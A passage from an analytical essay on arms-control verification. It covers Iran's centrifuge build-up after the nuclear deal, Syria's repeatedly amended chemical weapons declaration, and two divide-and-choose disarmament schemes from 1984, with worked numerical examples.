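Inspectors could therefore rule out centrifuges at a particular place if they had grounds to look there, but never across the whole country.

### What Iran installed after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in steps, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. From then on, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors could not count new rotors or confirm that stored centrifuges were still in storage. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

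Security was one source of friction between Iran and the IAEA. In November 2021 Radio Farda reported that Iran was investigating whether saboteurs had used the agency's cameras to help attack a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. The agency categorically rejected the idea. Iran was keeping inspectors out at the time, and a senior diplomat said the agency couldn't tell whether the workshop was operating.

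The table shows the number of installed cascades in the main Natanz plant over time. The figures for 2022 come from *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), and the others come from the IAEA and the deal.

| Model | February 2015 | Limit under the deal | September 2022 report | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 90 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| IR-2m | 6 | 0 | 6 | 39 |
| IR-4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
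| IR-6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 30 | 47 | 101 |

By 2022 Iran had half as many cascades in this plant as in 2015, but more advanced ones. It was installing four more IR-2m cascades. Its operating capacity across all sites had reached about 16,600 SWU a year, up from 12,600 in the previous reporting period.

Iran had installed ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow by May 2025. Just before Israel attacked in June, Iran's three enrichment plants held 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, according to a September 2025 IAEA report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Iran International reported that the Institute for Science and International Security put the total closer to 22,000, including about 14,700 advanced models.

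On that estimate, Iran had only about 11% more centrifuges than before the deal. But its installed capacity had grown to roughly 55,000 SWU a year, two and a half times the earlier figure, even assuming that every advanced machine had no more capacity than an IR-4. The true increase was probably larger, since the IR-6 is more powerful than the IR-4. Anyone tracking only the number of centrifuges would have missed almost all of this growth in capacity.

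### Storage or destruction

The parties knew how to disable equipment permanently. Iran had to fill the openings in the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. It also had to remove the rotors from one IR-1 cascade at the pilot plant and inject epoxy resin into the pipes. The deal required only storage for almost all the other centrifuges, including every surplus IR-2m.

In its 2015 *Iran deal analysis*, the Bipartisan Policy Center asked where Iran would keep the centrifuges it removed and whether it would take them apart. Iran kept them at Natanz, in the same plant most of them had come from. Its consent to monitoring kept them out of use, so the reduction lasted only as long as that consent. AI chips held in storage would pose the same problem. The Institute for Science and International Security argued in January 2022 that a renewed deal should require advanced centrifuges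 to be destroyed, not just mothballed, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*.

Destruction would have helped, but less than this history suggests. The 1,172 IR-2ms installed before the deal were enough to fill the six cascades that Iran had in the main plant in 2022, so losing them would have delayed those cascades. By May 2025, however, Iran had 40 full IR-2m cascades at Natanz, or nearly 7,000 machines. It must have built more than four-fifths of them after the deal, unless it had been hiding a large stock. The stored IR-1s mattered even less. Iran seems to have added only about 1,200 of them to the 6,104 it had been allowed to keep installed, presumably because it had better machines.

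Iran's ability to manufacture centrifuges therefore mattered more than its stored centrifuges. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* points out that a country can halt production and reduce its stocks but can't unlearn what it knows. The deal addressed this with controls on rotors, which lapsed together with the monitoring of the stored centrifuges.

### Were the limits on advanced machines strict enough?

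Supporters could point to the removal of more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98% of Iran's uranium stockpile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists among the deal's results. Even the Institute for Science and International Security, a frequent critic, described a three-year lull in the deployment of advanced centrifuges under the deal.

Critics objected mainly that the limits were temporary. From the end of year eight, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year without rotors, and after year ten it could make complete machines. After 15 years it could enrich uranium at Fordow again, with advanced centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) warned that Iran had said it would expand rapidly as the limits ended, which would significantly shorten the breakout time. The Washington Institute added that nobody outside Iran knew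 how well the IR-1s performed, so even the initial breakout estimate of one year might be wrong.

The critics were right that the deal only postponed a larger programme. But if Iran had kept to the deal's schedule, it could have made at most about 550 IR-6s and IR-8s by May 2025, all without rotors. It actually had about 14,700 advanced machines installed by then. The limits on each model were strict enough while they lasted, but they offered much less protection if the deal collapsed, because Iran had kept its machines, its workshops and a small research programme that went on improving its designs.

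### After the bombing

Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz and had hit or destroyed several buildings where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran declared in October 2025 that the deal was over, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. The United States and Israel began a second round of attacks on 28 February 2026.

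Bombing presumably destroyed thousands of centrifuges that the deal would only have stored, but inspectors have been unable to count those that remain. The IAEA said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued in June, that it could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was still making them. Iran had told the agency in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States disputed this in September in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), citing the agency's view that no technical or safety reason prevented access. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

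Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. As of 13 November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where it was or whether it contained any nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

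## Syria's chemical weapons and a declaration that kept changing

Inspectors in Iran could never rule out undeclared centrifuges, whereas Syria did have undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, on 14 September 2013. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them all up the next year, but inspectors were still finding undeclared bombs and rockets in 2026.

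### A duty to declare and destroy everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons entirely. A state that has them must declare and destroy them all, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that it does. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists what a declaration must contain: the total quantity of each chemical; the name, coordinates and a detailed diagram of each storage site; and an inventory of what each site holds, including empty munitions.

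An owner could still try to leave its most useful stocks until last. The convention limits this by sorting weapons into three categories, each with a timetable that starts in 1997, when the convention entered into force. Schedule 1 is the convention's list of chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas.

| Category | Contents | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals | At least 1% within 3 years, 20% within 5, 45% within 7 and everything within 10 |
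| 2 | Weapons based on any other chemical | Equal yearly amounts, finished within 5 years |
| 3 | Unfilled munitions and specialised equipment | Equal yearly amounts, finished within 5 years |

As under the CFE Treaty, progress in one category doesn't count towards another. *Order of destruction*, the part of the convention that sets out this scheme, gives "levelling out" as its basic principle. For example, if two owners start with 40,000 and 30,000 tonnes, the gap between them shrinks from 10,000 to 5,500 tonnes once each has destroyed 45%.

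Within Category 1, an owner can still start with what it values least, as with tanks under the CFE Treaty. If its stock is half mustard gas and half nerve agent, it could meet every deadline through year seven by destroying only mustard gas. It could keep all its nerve agent until the last three years, when it would have to destroy that too.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after the treaty's ten-year deadline for destroying stockpiles had passed, so in November 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council set it a separate timetable. The most dangerous chemicals had to leave the country by the end of December and the rest by 5 February 2014. Syria missed both dates, and shipments continued until June.

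### The 2013 declaration

Syria joined the convention weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs, killed more than a thousand people. Russia and the United States had pressed it to join, and it hoped to avert American air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* noted at the time that the declared tonnage was a third larger than outsiders had assumed. The declaration could still have been incomplete, even though the larger figure might have looked like candour.

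A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations ran until September 2014. According to the OPCW, all the declared weapons left Syria as a result, and the agency verified their destruction abroad. It also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world, points out that the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, although some people on social media concluded that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

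If the owner of the example 300-item force left 30 Xs off its declaration and destroyed the other 270 items, it would retain 18% of the threat. It would retain the same share under an agreement that required a 90% cut and let it choose the items. An owner can therefore choose what to keep even under a total ban, by leaving those items off the list. Inspectors who checked only the listed items would find them all destroyed.

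### How inspectors tested the list

The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to look for gaps. The basic tool for this kind of work is a balance:

$$\text{missing} = \text{made or imported} - \text{used} - \text{destroyed earlier} - \text{declared}$$

Suppose a factory's records show 500 finished bomb casings. The owner declares 300 and says that it used 120 in tests and scrapped 50. That leaves 30 unaccounted for. They may be in a bunker, or a clerk may have miscounted. An owner that wrote all the records can also make them show that no casings are missing.

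Inspectors therefore need evidence that the owner finds harder to control:

- **Samples.** Chemicals leave traces in soil, equipment and containers. Inspectors can compare these with the chemicals that the owner says it handled at a site.
- **Production records.** Purchase orders, batch logs and transport papers should agree with each other. A forger would have to change all of them consistently.
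- **Munitions.** Inspectors can compare the types and numbers on the list with factory output and with remnants found after attacks.
- **Interviews.** Former staff can describe work that the owner never wrote down. In OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the agency reports that interviews with former Syrian experts supported its view that the old government hadn't declared the whole programme.
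- **Site visits.** Inspectors can check whether a building matches its description, and look in places that aren't on the list.

Syria's use of chemical weapons provided some of the strongest evidence that its declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Executive Council treated this as proof that the earlier declaration and destruction hadn't covered the whole programme. However, Syria could have made the sarin after 2014, which would have been at least as serious a violation but wouldn't have shown that the 2013 declaration was wrong.

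Checking a declaration can cost more than destroying the weapons it lists. By March 2026, governments had given or pledged €64 million to the OPCW's fund for its Syria missions, which also investigate attacks. The separate fund for destroying Syria's declared weapons had received a little over €48 million, although some countries also helped in kind.

### What a trace of one chemical could prove

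In November 2018 the OPCW detected an undeclared chemical at Barzah, a site of Syria's military research centre. It was listed in Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them but also have some legitimate uses. In July 2023 the OPCW was still waiting for information it had requested about the finding, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*.

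The result showed that the chemical had been at Barzah and that Syria hadn't accounted for it. But inspectors couldn't tell from a trace whether there had been a gram or a tonne, when it arrived, or whether anyone had put it into a weapon. It might have arrived on equipment from a declared site. Nearly five years without a proper answer made an innocent explanation less likely, but inspectors still had no quantity to enter in their balance.

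Stronger evidence came from several badly corroded, buried barrels that the OPCW sampled in August 2025. They contained a chemical warfare agent, which is much harder to explain innocently than a Schedule 2 chemical. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the agency took four more samples in January 2026 and found a second agent that had not been detected in the first set. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a site is clean because a few samples were. The findings also don't establish whether somebody had hidden a reserve or dumped waste.

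### Honest corrections and forced ones

Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by September 2021 (Al-Bab, 2021) and 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). In these amendments, Syria admitted to parts of its programme that it should have declared at the start, whereas the parties to New START updated their databases mostly to record changes in their forces.

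The list of sites seems to have grown too. Al-Bab gives the 2013 total as 41 facilities at 23 sites, whereas the OPCW (2025) counts 46 at 26. The OPCW says its figures come from the initial declaration, but amendments probably explain the difference.

A government compiling its list quickly during a civil war was likely to make some mistakes, and Al-Bab accepts that some omissions may have been unintentional. An owner that discovers an honest mistake can report it before inspectors find it, explain how it happened and hand over records for checking related entries. Each correction should then leave fewer open questions.

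Syria's amendments mostly followed a different pattern. Al-Bab attributes them to discoveries by investigators. In 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, complained that many Syrian answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". The inspectors have raised 26 issues since 2014, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The OPCW says that the other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors couldn't verify. Britain told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the whereabouts of several hundred tons of agent remained unclear. (That is a gap in the accounts, and some of the agent may no longer have existed.)

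Russia disagreed. Its delegate said in December 2023 that Syria had fully met its obligations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*.

An owner that can amend its list without penalty has little reason to be honest at the start. If inspectors find a fifth of what it hid, and it only has to add those items to the list, it keeps the other four-fifths. The convention's members eventually punished Syria in April 2021 by suspending its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member. But they were responding mainly to the Ltamenah attacks, and Syria had by then spent more than seven years amending its declaration. The penalty was also mild for a government fighting for survival.

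### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back. Its teams have worked in Syria since March 2025. The agency has information that more than 100 places beyond the 26 declared locations may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. It thought at least four of the locations it had visited might have to be declared.

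In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number of munitions at more than 70 and said the finds also included ingredients for sarin. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said some bombs were of the type that aircraft dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017 (United Nations (2026)). The rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in August 2013.

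These finds are small compared with 1,300 tonnes, but the Ghouta attack used as few as ten rockets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Failing to find a few dozen munitions can therefore matter a great deal if the owner also has chemical agent to fill them.

Syria amended its declaration again in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Defence24 counts three amendments that month, which would bring the total to 23.

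The foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said that his government "took the initiative to correct the declaration we inherited" (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). But the amendments followed the May discoveries, just as Assad's had followed earlier ones, so we can't tell from the sequence alone whether the correction was honest or forced. Better evidence of good faith is that the new government helped inspectors reach the sites, let them interview former staff and gave them documents. It also has little reason to protect Assad's secrets, and it wants sanctions relief. An analyst in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* argues that accountability is advancing because it serves Syrian interests, "not because outside enforcement finally worked".

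The inspectors had correctly judged for more than a decade that the list was incomplete, but they found the bombs only after a change of government gave them access. Methods that can expose a false declaration may not help much in finding what it leaves out.

In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, so they belonged to Category 3. Any chemical agent that Assad's government kept is more dangerous, and is still largely unaccounted for.

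The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, with 19 issues still open. The 2021 decision required Syria to resolve them all first, but in November 2025 the members agreed that the Council could take progress into account instead. This was reasonable, since the new government may be unable to answer questions about a programme it didn't run, but it leaves the OPCW with less leverage if cooperation fades.

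### What the finds imply about the earlier lists

The May discoveries confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete throughout Assad's rule, even after 20 amendments. The Ghouta-type rockets are the best evidence that the omissions began in 2013, because Syria was using that type before it declared anything. Individual rockets could be newer, so dating them would help settle when the omissions began. Britain regards the finds as further proof that Assad tried to deceive other governments. UN News' *Syria* reports that Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

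Nobody can yet calculate what share of its chemical weapons Syria retained, because nobody, including the new government, knows how much it had. Al-Shaibani said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records, and that landmines and damaged buildings were slowing the search. Even known items can disappear before they are declared. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation.

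In early November 2026 an OPCW team identified more equipment probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. The agency's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced the discovery on 24 November. Syria may therefore have to amend its declaration again.

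## The 1984 point-count plan: the opponent sets the values, the owner chooses

Under a 1984 plan for cutting American and Soviet nuclear forces, each side would have assigned values to the other's weapons, and the owner would then have chosen which to give up. The plan would have started from what each side knew about the other, whereas inspectors in Syria had to start from the Syrian government's own list.

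The Christian Science Monitor published the plan on 9 March 1984 in *A fresh start*, whose online copy names no author. Arms talks were in recess, and the author wanted to do away with long negotiations over how threatening each weapon was. The two forces were hard to compare. The Scowcroft Commission's last letter to President Reagan, quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The New Nuclear Debates*, named their "very different composition" as a principal barrier to reductions. The commission attributed this to history, strategy and military tradition, so neither side was likely to rebuild its force just to make counting easier.

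### How the plan would work

Each superpower would be both an owner and an opponent, and each year would go as follows:

1. Rate. Each side distributes 1,000 points over the other's weapons, giving the most to those it finds most threatening.
2. Exchange. Each side passes its ratings to the other.
3. Choose. Each owner picks any mix of its own weapons that adds up to 100 points, or 10%. (The author offered both numbers as examples.)
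4. Announce. Both sides reveal their choices simultaneously, so that neither knows the other's plans in advance. The author suggested doing this at the opening of the UN General Assembly.
5. Eliminate. An international agency could verify the disposal.
6. Rate again. The next year, both sides distribute a new 1,000 points over whatever is left. They stop at an agreed minimum.

The article assumes that each side can rate the other's forces using satellites and electronic sensors, as both sides' intelligence services were already doing. It doesn't ask for a baseline declaration.

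Annual percentage cuts were an older idea. FAS says it invented the version that President Carter proposed to the Soviet Union at the 1979 Vienna summit, which would have reduced the limits and sublimits of SALT II a little each year. The 1984 plan added a rule that the opponent sets the point values used to calculate the percentage.

Under the plan, the two governments would still have had to negotiate the annual percentage, which weapons to include, what counted as elimination and when to stop.

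### The owner's cheapest way to pay

An owner will want to lose as little as possible of what it values. For each type of weapon $i$, let $v_i$ be the value of one item to the owner, $p_i$ the points that the opponent has given it, $n_i$ the number held and $x_i$ the number given up. The owner's problem is then to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \ge 100, \quad 0 \le x_i \le n_i$$

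If items are divisible, the owner calculates $v_i/p_i$, the value it loses per point, and first eliminates the type with the lowest ratio.

In the force of 100 Xs, 100 Ys and 100 Zs, the owner values the three groups at 50%, 30% and 20% of its total value. An honest opponent gives the groups 600, 300 and 100 points.

| Type | Value of one item to the owner | Points for one item | Items needed for 100 points | Owner's loss |
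|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5% | 6 | 16.7 | 8.3% |
| Y | 0.3% | 3 | 33.3 | 10% |
| Z | 0.2% | 1 | 100 | 20% |

The owner gives up about 17 Xs. It loses 8.3% of its force by its own valuation, and the threat to the opponent falls by 10%, compared with 3% under a cut by count.

Under the point-count plan, scrapping outmoded weapons no longer helps an owner much. In the SALT talks, according to Time, the Soviets agreed only very reluctantly to scrap small numbers of some of their most outmoded weapons. Under the plan, an owner that wanted to make its required reduction entirely in Zs would have to scrap all 100 of them.

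The plan also compares well with applying the percentage to each type separately, as FAS wanted to do with SALT II's limits. Under separate cuts, the owner would give up ten of each type. The threat would fall by the same 10%, but the owner would lose 10% instead of 8.3%.

The difference between cutting by points and cutting by a plain count is larger in absolute terms for deeper cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seek 50% Nuclear Arms Cut* reported that when the Soviet Union offered to halve both arsenals in 1985, American experts worried about which weapons each side would have left. Halving the example force by count removes 25% of the threat if the owner picks, while halving it by honestly assigned points removes 50%.

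#### What each side can count on

If the opponent rates honestly, every mix worth 100 points removes 10% of the threat as the opponent sees it, so the opponent doesn't need to know what the owner will choose. The owner can always give up a tenth of each type, which is worth exactly 100 points under any ratings, so it never has to lose more than 10% of the total value by its own estimate.

Neither guarantee ensures that the most dangerous weapons will go. Suppose the owner valued the Xs at 70%, the Ys at 20% and the Zs at 10%. It would then give up 33 Ys, lose 6.7% by its own valuation and keep every X. The threat would still fall by 10%, but an opponent that mainly feared a surprise attack by the Xs might be disappointed. The essay in Time that criticised SALT II's counting called for eliminating multiple warheads within about ten years. Under the point-count plan, an owner could have kept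 its missiles with multiple warheads if it prized them enough to give up more of its other weapons.

#### Units that nobody has to negotiate

Chalmers observed in *Reciprocal Disarmament* (1991) that no treaty can quantify every important aspect of military strength. The point-count plan avoids part of this problem because the treaty doesn't have to quantify anything. Each side can take account of accuracy, warning time or whatever else worries it when it assigns points to the other's weapons. Under such a plan, Russia could have assigned points to the unused warhead space on American missiles, which New START didn't limit.

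Science for Peace, a Canadian group, published another proposal that would let each country choose its own mix of cuts. It would measure cuts by the military budget because a budget covers everything, including troops. A budget is easier to agree on than a list of values, but it measures cost rather than threat. An owner could get full credit for retiring weapons that were expensive to maintain but threatened nobody.

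### What an opponent gains by lying

Exaggerating its fear of the Xs would backfire for an opponent that wants to get rid of them. If it put all 1,000 points on the Xs, each would be worth ten points, so the owner could meet its quota by eliminating ten of them. The threat would then fall by 6% instead of 10%.

The opponent gains by understating the threat from the Xs, because each one then earns fewer points and the owner has to give up more of them. But if the opponent understates it too much, the owner will give up something else instead. The table shows several possibilities.

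| Points for Xs, Ys and Zs | What the owner gives up | Owner's loss | Fall in threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 0, 0 | 10 Xs | 5% | 6% |
| 600, 300, 100 (honest) | 16.7 Xs | 8.3% | 10% |
| 550, 300, 150 | 18.2 Xs | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 501, 300, 199 | 20 Xs | 10% | 12% |
| 480, 300, 220 | 45.5 Zs | 9.1% | 4.5% |

The opponent does best by rating the Xs just above 500, the Ys at 300 and the Zs just below 200, almost exactly matching the owner's values. The owner then slightly prefers giving up Xs, and gives up 20 of them. No lie can achieve more than the resulting 12% reduction in threat, because the owner never has to lose more than 10% of its own value, and Xs remove the most threat per unit of value lost.

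To get this result, the opponent has to know the owner's values almost perfectly. If it misjudges them slightly and gives the Xs 480 points and the Zs 220, the owner eliminates about 45 Zs and the threat falls by only 4.5%. The opponent has risked 5.5 percentage points of threat reduction to gain two. If these were the only two possible outcomes, it would need to be about 73% sure of success for the lie to be worth trying.

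A more cautious lie, such as 550 points for the Xs, leaves more room for error but gains less than one point. Honest rating is the only strategy that guarantees a 10% fall, because any other distribution of points overrates something, and the owner might choose to eliminate that.

Lying would probably become easier over time, because each choice reveals something about the owner's values. An owner that gives up Xs when they earn six points and Zs earn one must value an X at less than six Zs. If it later gives up Zs when an X earns 4.8 points and a Z earns 2.2, it must value an X at more than about 2.2 Zs (the true figure is 2.5). The owner could hide its preferences by sometimes giving up a mix it values more, but giving up Ys instead of Xs would lose it an extra 1.7% of its force in the first year.

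Successful lies might not do much harm to the process. If both sides lied perfectly, each would lose 20 Xs instead of 17, so they would disarm faster. Failed lies are worse, and they hurt the liar most.

### Rating again every year

Each year's cut is 10% of the threat that remains. If the opponent rates honestly, its opinion of each item stays the same and nobody adds weapons, the fraction of the threat left after $t$ cuts is $0.9^t$. The threat halves in

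$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

In practice the seventh annual cut would take it past the halfway point.

| Cuts made | Xs given up in the latest cut | Xs left | Threat left | Owner's value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 54.8 | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 10.9 | 31.7 | 59% | 66% |
| 7 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 48% | 57% |

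The owner would give up only Xs during this period and start on the Ys in the ninth year. Because the opponent spreads the same 1,000 points over a shrinking force, the value of each X rises from six points to about 12.5 after seven cuts. The eighth cut therefore takes only eight Xs.

If the opponent's opinions stay the same, the new ratings only rescale the old ones, but they matter when something changes. If the owner fits its remaining Ys with better guidance, the opponent can raise their points the next year, whereas under the CFE Treaty a modernised tank still counted as one tank. The opponent can also react to how the remaining weapons work together. For example, if the owner had relied on the Xs to clear the way for the Ys, losing most of the Xs might make the Ys much less dangerous.

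Revision also lets the opponent correct crude categories. Suppose the 100 Xs are really 50 good ones, each posing 0.8% of the original total threat, and 50 poor ones, each posing 0.4%. If the opponent gives all of them six points, the owner will presumably hand over the poor ones, and the first cut will remove 6.7% of the threat instead of 10%. Once the opponent notices, it can rate the two groups separately, whereas under an ordinary treaty it would have to negotiate a new sublimit.

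### What the opponent doesn't know, and what it reveals

The plan depends more on intelligence than any of the treaties did, because an opponent can't assign points to a weapon it doesn't know about. If the owner hid 20 of its Xs, the opponent would see only 88% of the real threat, and the first cut would remove 8.8% of the total. After seven cuts, 54% of the original threat would remain instead of 48%, and the hidden Xs would make up 22% of it, up from 12% at the start.

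An owner could also cheat by displaying weapons that didn't work. The opponent would assign points to ten dummy Xs as if they were real, and the owner could then eliminate them and lose almost nothing. To meet its first quota, it would also have to eliminate fewer than eight real Xs, and the threat would fall by 4.6%. The agency that checked disposal would therefore need to establish that each item was a real weapon, which usually requires a closer inspection than the owner wants to allow.

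Otherwise the owner would have to disclose very little. It wouldn't have to say which of its weapons were accurate or reliable, and only its choices would reveal its preferences. The opponent would disclose more, because its ratings could show what it knew about the owner's weapons. Suppose the owner had secretly improved the Zs. If their rating jumped, the owner would learn that the opponent knew and might start looking for the spy. If their rating stayed at one point each, the owner would know that the opponent hadn't found out.

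High ratings could be just as revealing, because they would show the owner where the opponent felt vulnerable. A government might reasonably hesitate to send its rival an annual list of the weapons it was least able to defend against. It could hide its weaknesses by rating some weapons falsely, but then it would lose the guaranteed 10%.

### Submarines don't come in tenths

With hundreds of similar missiles, having to give up whole ones hardly matters. The owner in the example can't give up 16.7 Xs, but it can give up 17 for 102 points, or 16 Xs, one Y and one Z for exactly 100. Either way, it loses 8.5% of its force instead of 8.3%.

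A missile submarine is harder to fit into a quota. If the opponent rated one at 150 points, the owner would have to either exceed the 100-point quota by half or keep the submarine and meet the quota with other weapons. The opponent could exploit this by rating a submarine only as a whole, even if the owner would have been willing to disable some of its tubes. The article doesn't include a rule for such cases. The simplest fix would be to let the owner count any surplus towards the following year, but the surplus would need to carry over as a percentage because next year's points would have a different value.

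### Why the plan needed a freeze

The author thought the plan would work best alongside a freeze on testing and deploying new weapons. Without a freeze, an owner could add weapons as fast as it gave them up. The ratings always add up to 1,000 however large the force is, so they would show which weapons were most threatening but not whether the total threat was growing.

If the example owner deployed 20 new Xs just before the first cut, the threat would rise to 112% of its original level. The 10% cut would lower it only to 100.8%, yet the owner would have fully met its obligation. Any owner that increases its threat by more than about 11% between cuts becomes more dangerous every year.

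The Christian Science Monitor article argued that the plan would make a freeze easier to accept. President Reagan opposed a freeze, saying it would guarantee a Soviet lead. The author answered that percentage cuts take more from the larger arsenal and so move the two sides towards parity. Equal percentage cuts do shrink the gap, but a force that starts 20% larger stays 20% larger. The two would become equal only if both went down to the same minimum. Negotiators couldn't set that minimum in points, because each side always has 1,000, so they would need another unit and would again have to compare different kinds of weapon.

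The author expected the plan to encourage less threatening designs even without a freeze, because they would attract fewer points. The example was Midgetman, a small mobile missile with one warhead that the Scowcroft Commission had recommended. The missile would be hard for the Soviets to destroy in a first strike and would pose little first-strike threat to them.

The owner would have an incentive to build less threatening weapons, but it would take years to amount to much. Suppose the owner can build 20 missiles that are each worth as much to it as an X, together adding 10% to the value of its force. It can choose a design as threatening as an X or one only as threatening as a Z. In the first year, the less threatening design lets it keep weapons worth about 0.8% of its original force that it would otherwise give up. After seven cuts, the difference is 4.3%, nearly half of what the new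 missiles were worth.

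## Salter's proposal: the owner sets the values, the opponent chooses

In 1984, the year of the point-count plan, Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, proposed the reverse, in which each side would put values on its own weapons and its opponent would choose which ones to eliminate. He took his method from the way two children can share a cake. One cuts and the other chooses, so the one who cuts has a reason to cut evenly.

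### From cake to missiles

The cake rule is known as divide-and-choose. Singer (1963), an economist at Princeton, applied it to arms talks in *A bargaining model for disarmament negotiations*. According to the abstract, he thought ordinary verbal bargaining couldn't cope with thousands of different classes of weapon. In 1977 Francesco Calogero presented a "novel approach" to arms control negotiations at a Pugwash Conference, one of a series at which scientists discuss nuclear dangers. Deary (1986), in *The Wisdom of Deterrence*, describes Salter as developing both men's ideas. Salter set out his version in an unpublished paper in 1984 and in an article in 1986.

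Deary, a psychologist who supported nuclear deterrence, lists four barriers that Salter thought kept disarmament from starting: the two sides suspect each other, each always sees the other as stronger, verification makes everyone anxious, and they disagree about what their weapons are worth.

Salter wanted to use the two sides' disagreement over how much each weapon was worth. He expected accurate, quick-launching missiles to frighten an opponent more than they reassured their owner, and weapons that could survive an attack and strike back to do the opposite. An owner that valued its weapons by how safe they made it feel would therefore assign low values to the weapons its opponent most wanted to remove.

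Each round would go as follows:

1. Price. Each side lists all its nuclear weapons and divides 100% of their military value among them.
2. Exchange. Each side gives its list to the other.
3. Choose. Each side picks the weapons it finds most threatening from the other's list, up to an agreed total of about 1%. The two sides can announce their choices simultaneously and carry small differences forward as credits.
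4. Eliminate. Each owner dismantles the weapons that its opponent chose.
5. Price again. Each side recalculates the percentages for its remaining weapons, as Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, explains.

In Deary's example, a cruise missile is worth 0.04% of its owner's total, so the opponent could remove 25 of them in the first round. Spencer's example is the MX, a large American missile in a vulnerable silo. If the United States valued an MX half as much as a submarine-launched missile, the Soviet Union could remove twice as many MXs.

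The owner's values can also account for practical problems. If a weapon would be dangerous or expensive to take apart, the owner can give it a higher value without having to tell its opponent why.

### A 10% step in the example force

Let $q_i$ be the owner's price for one item of type $i$, $t_i$ the threat that the item poses to the opponent, $n_i$ the number held and $x_i$ the number removed. In a 10% step, the opponent's problem is to

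$$\text{maximise } \sum_i t_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i x_i \le 10, \quad 0 \le x_i \le n_i$$

The opponent starts with the type that has the highest $t_i/q_i$, the most threat removed per unit of declared value. In the force of 100 Xs, 100 Ys and 100 Zs, an honest owner declares that the three groups hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the force's value, and the opponent rates them at 60%, 30% and 10% of the threat. The ratio is 1.2 for an X, 1 for a Y and 0.5 for a Z. The opponent therefore picks 20 Xs, each valued at 0.5% of the force. The owner loses 10% of the force's value, and the threat falls by 12%.

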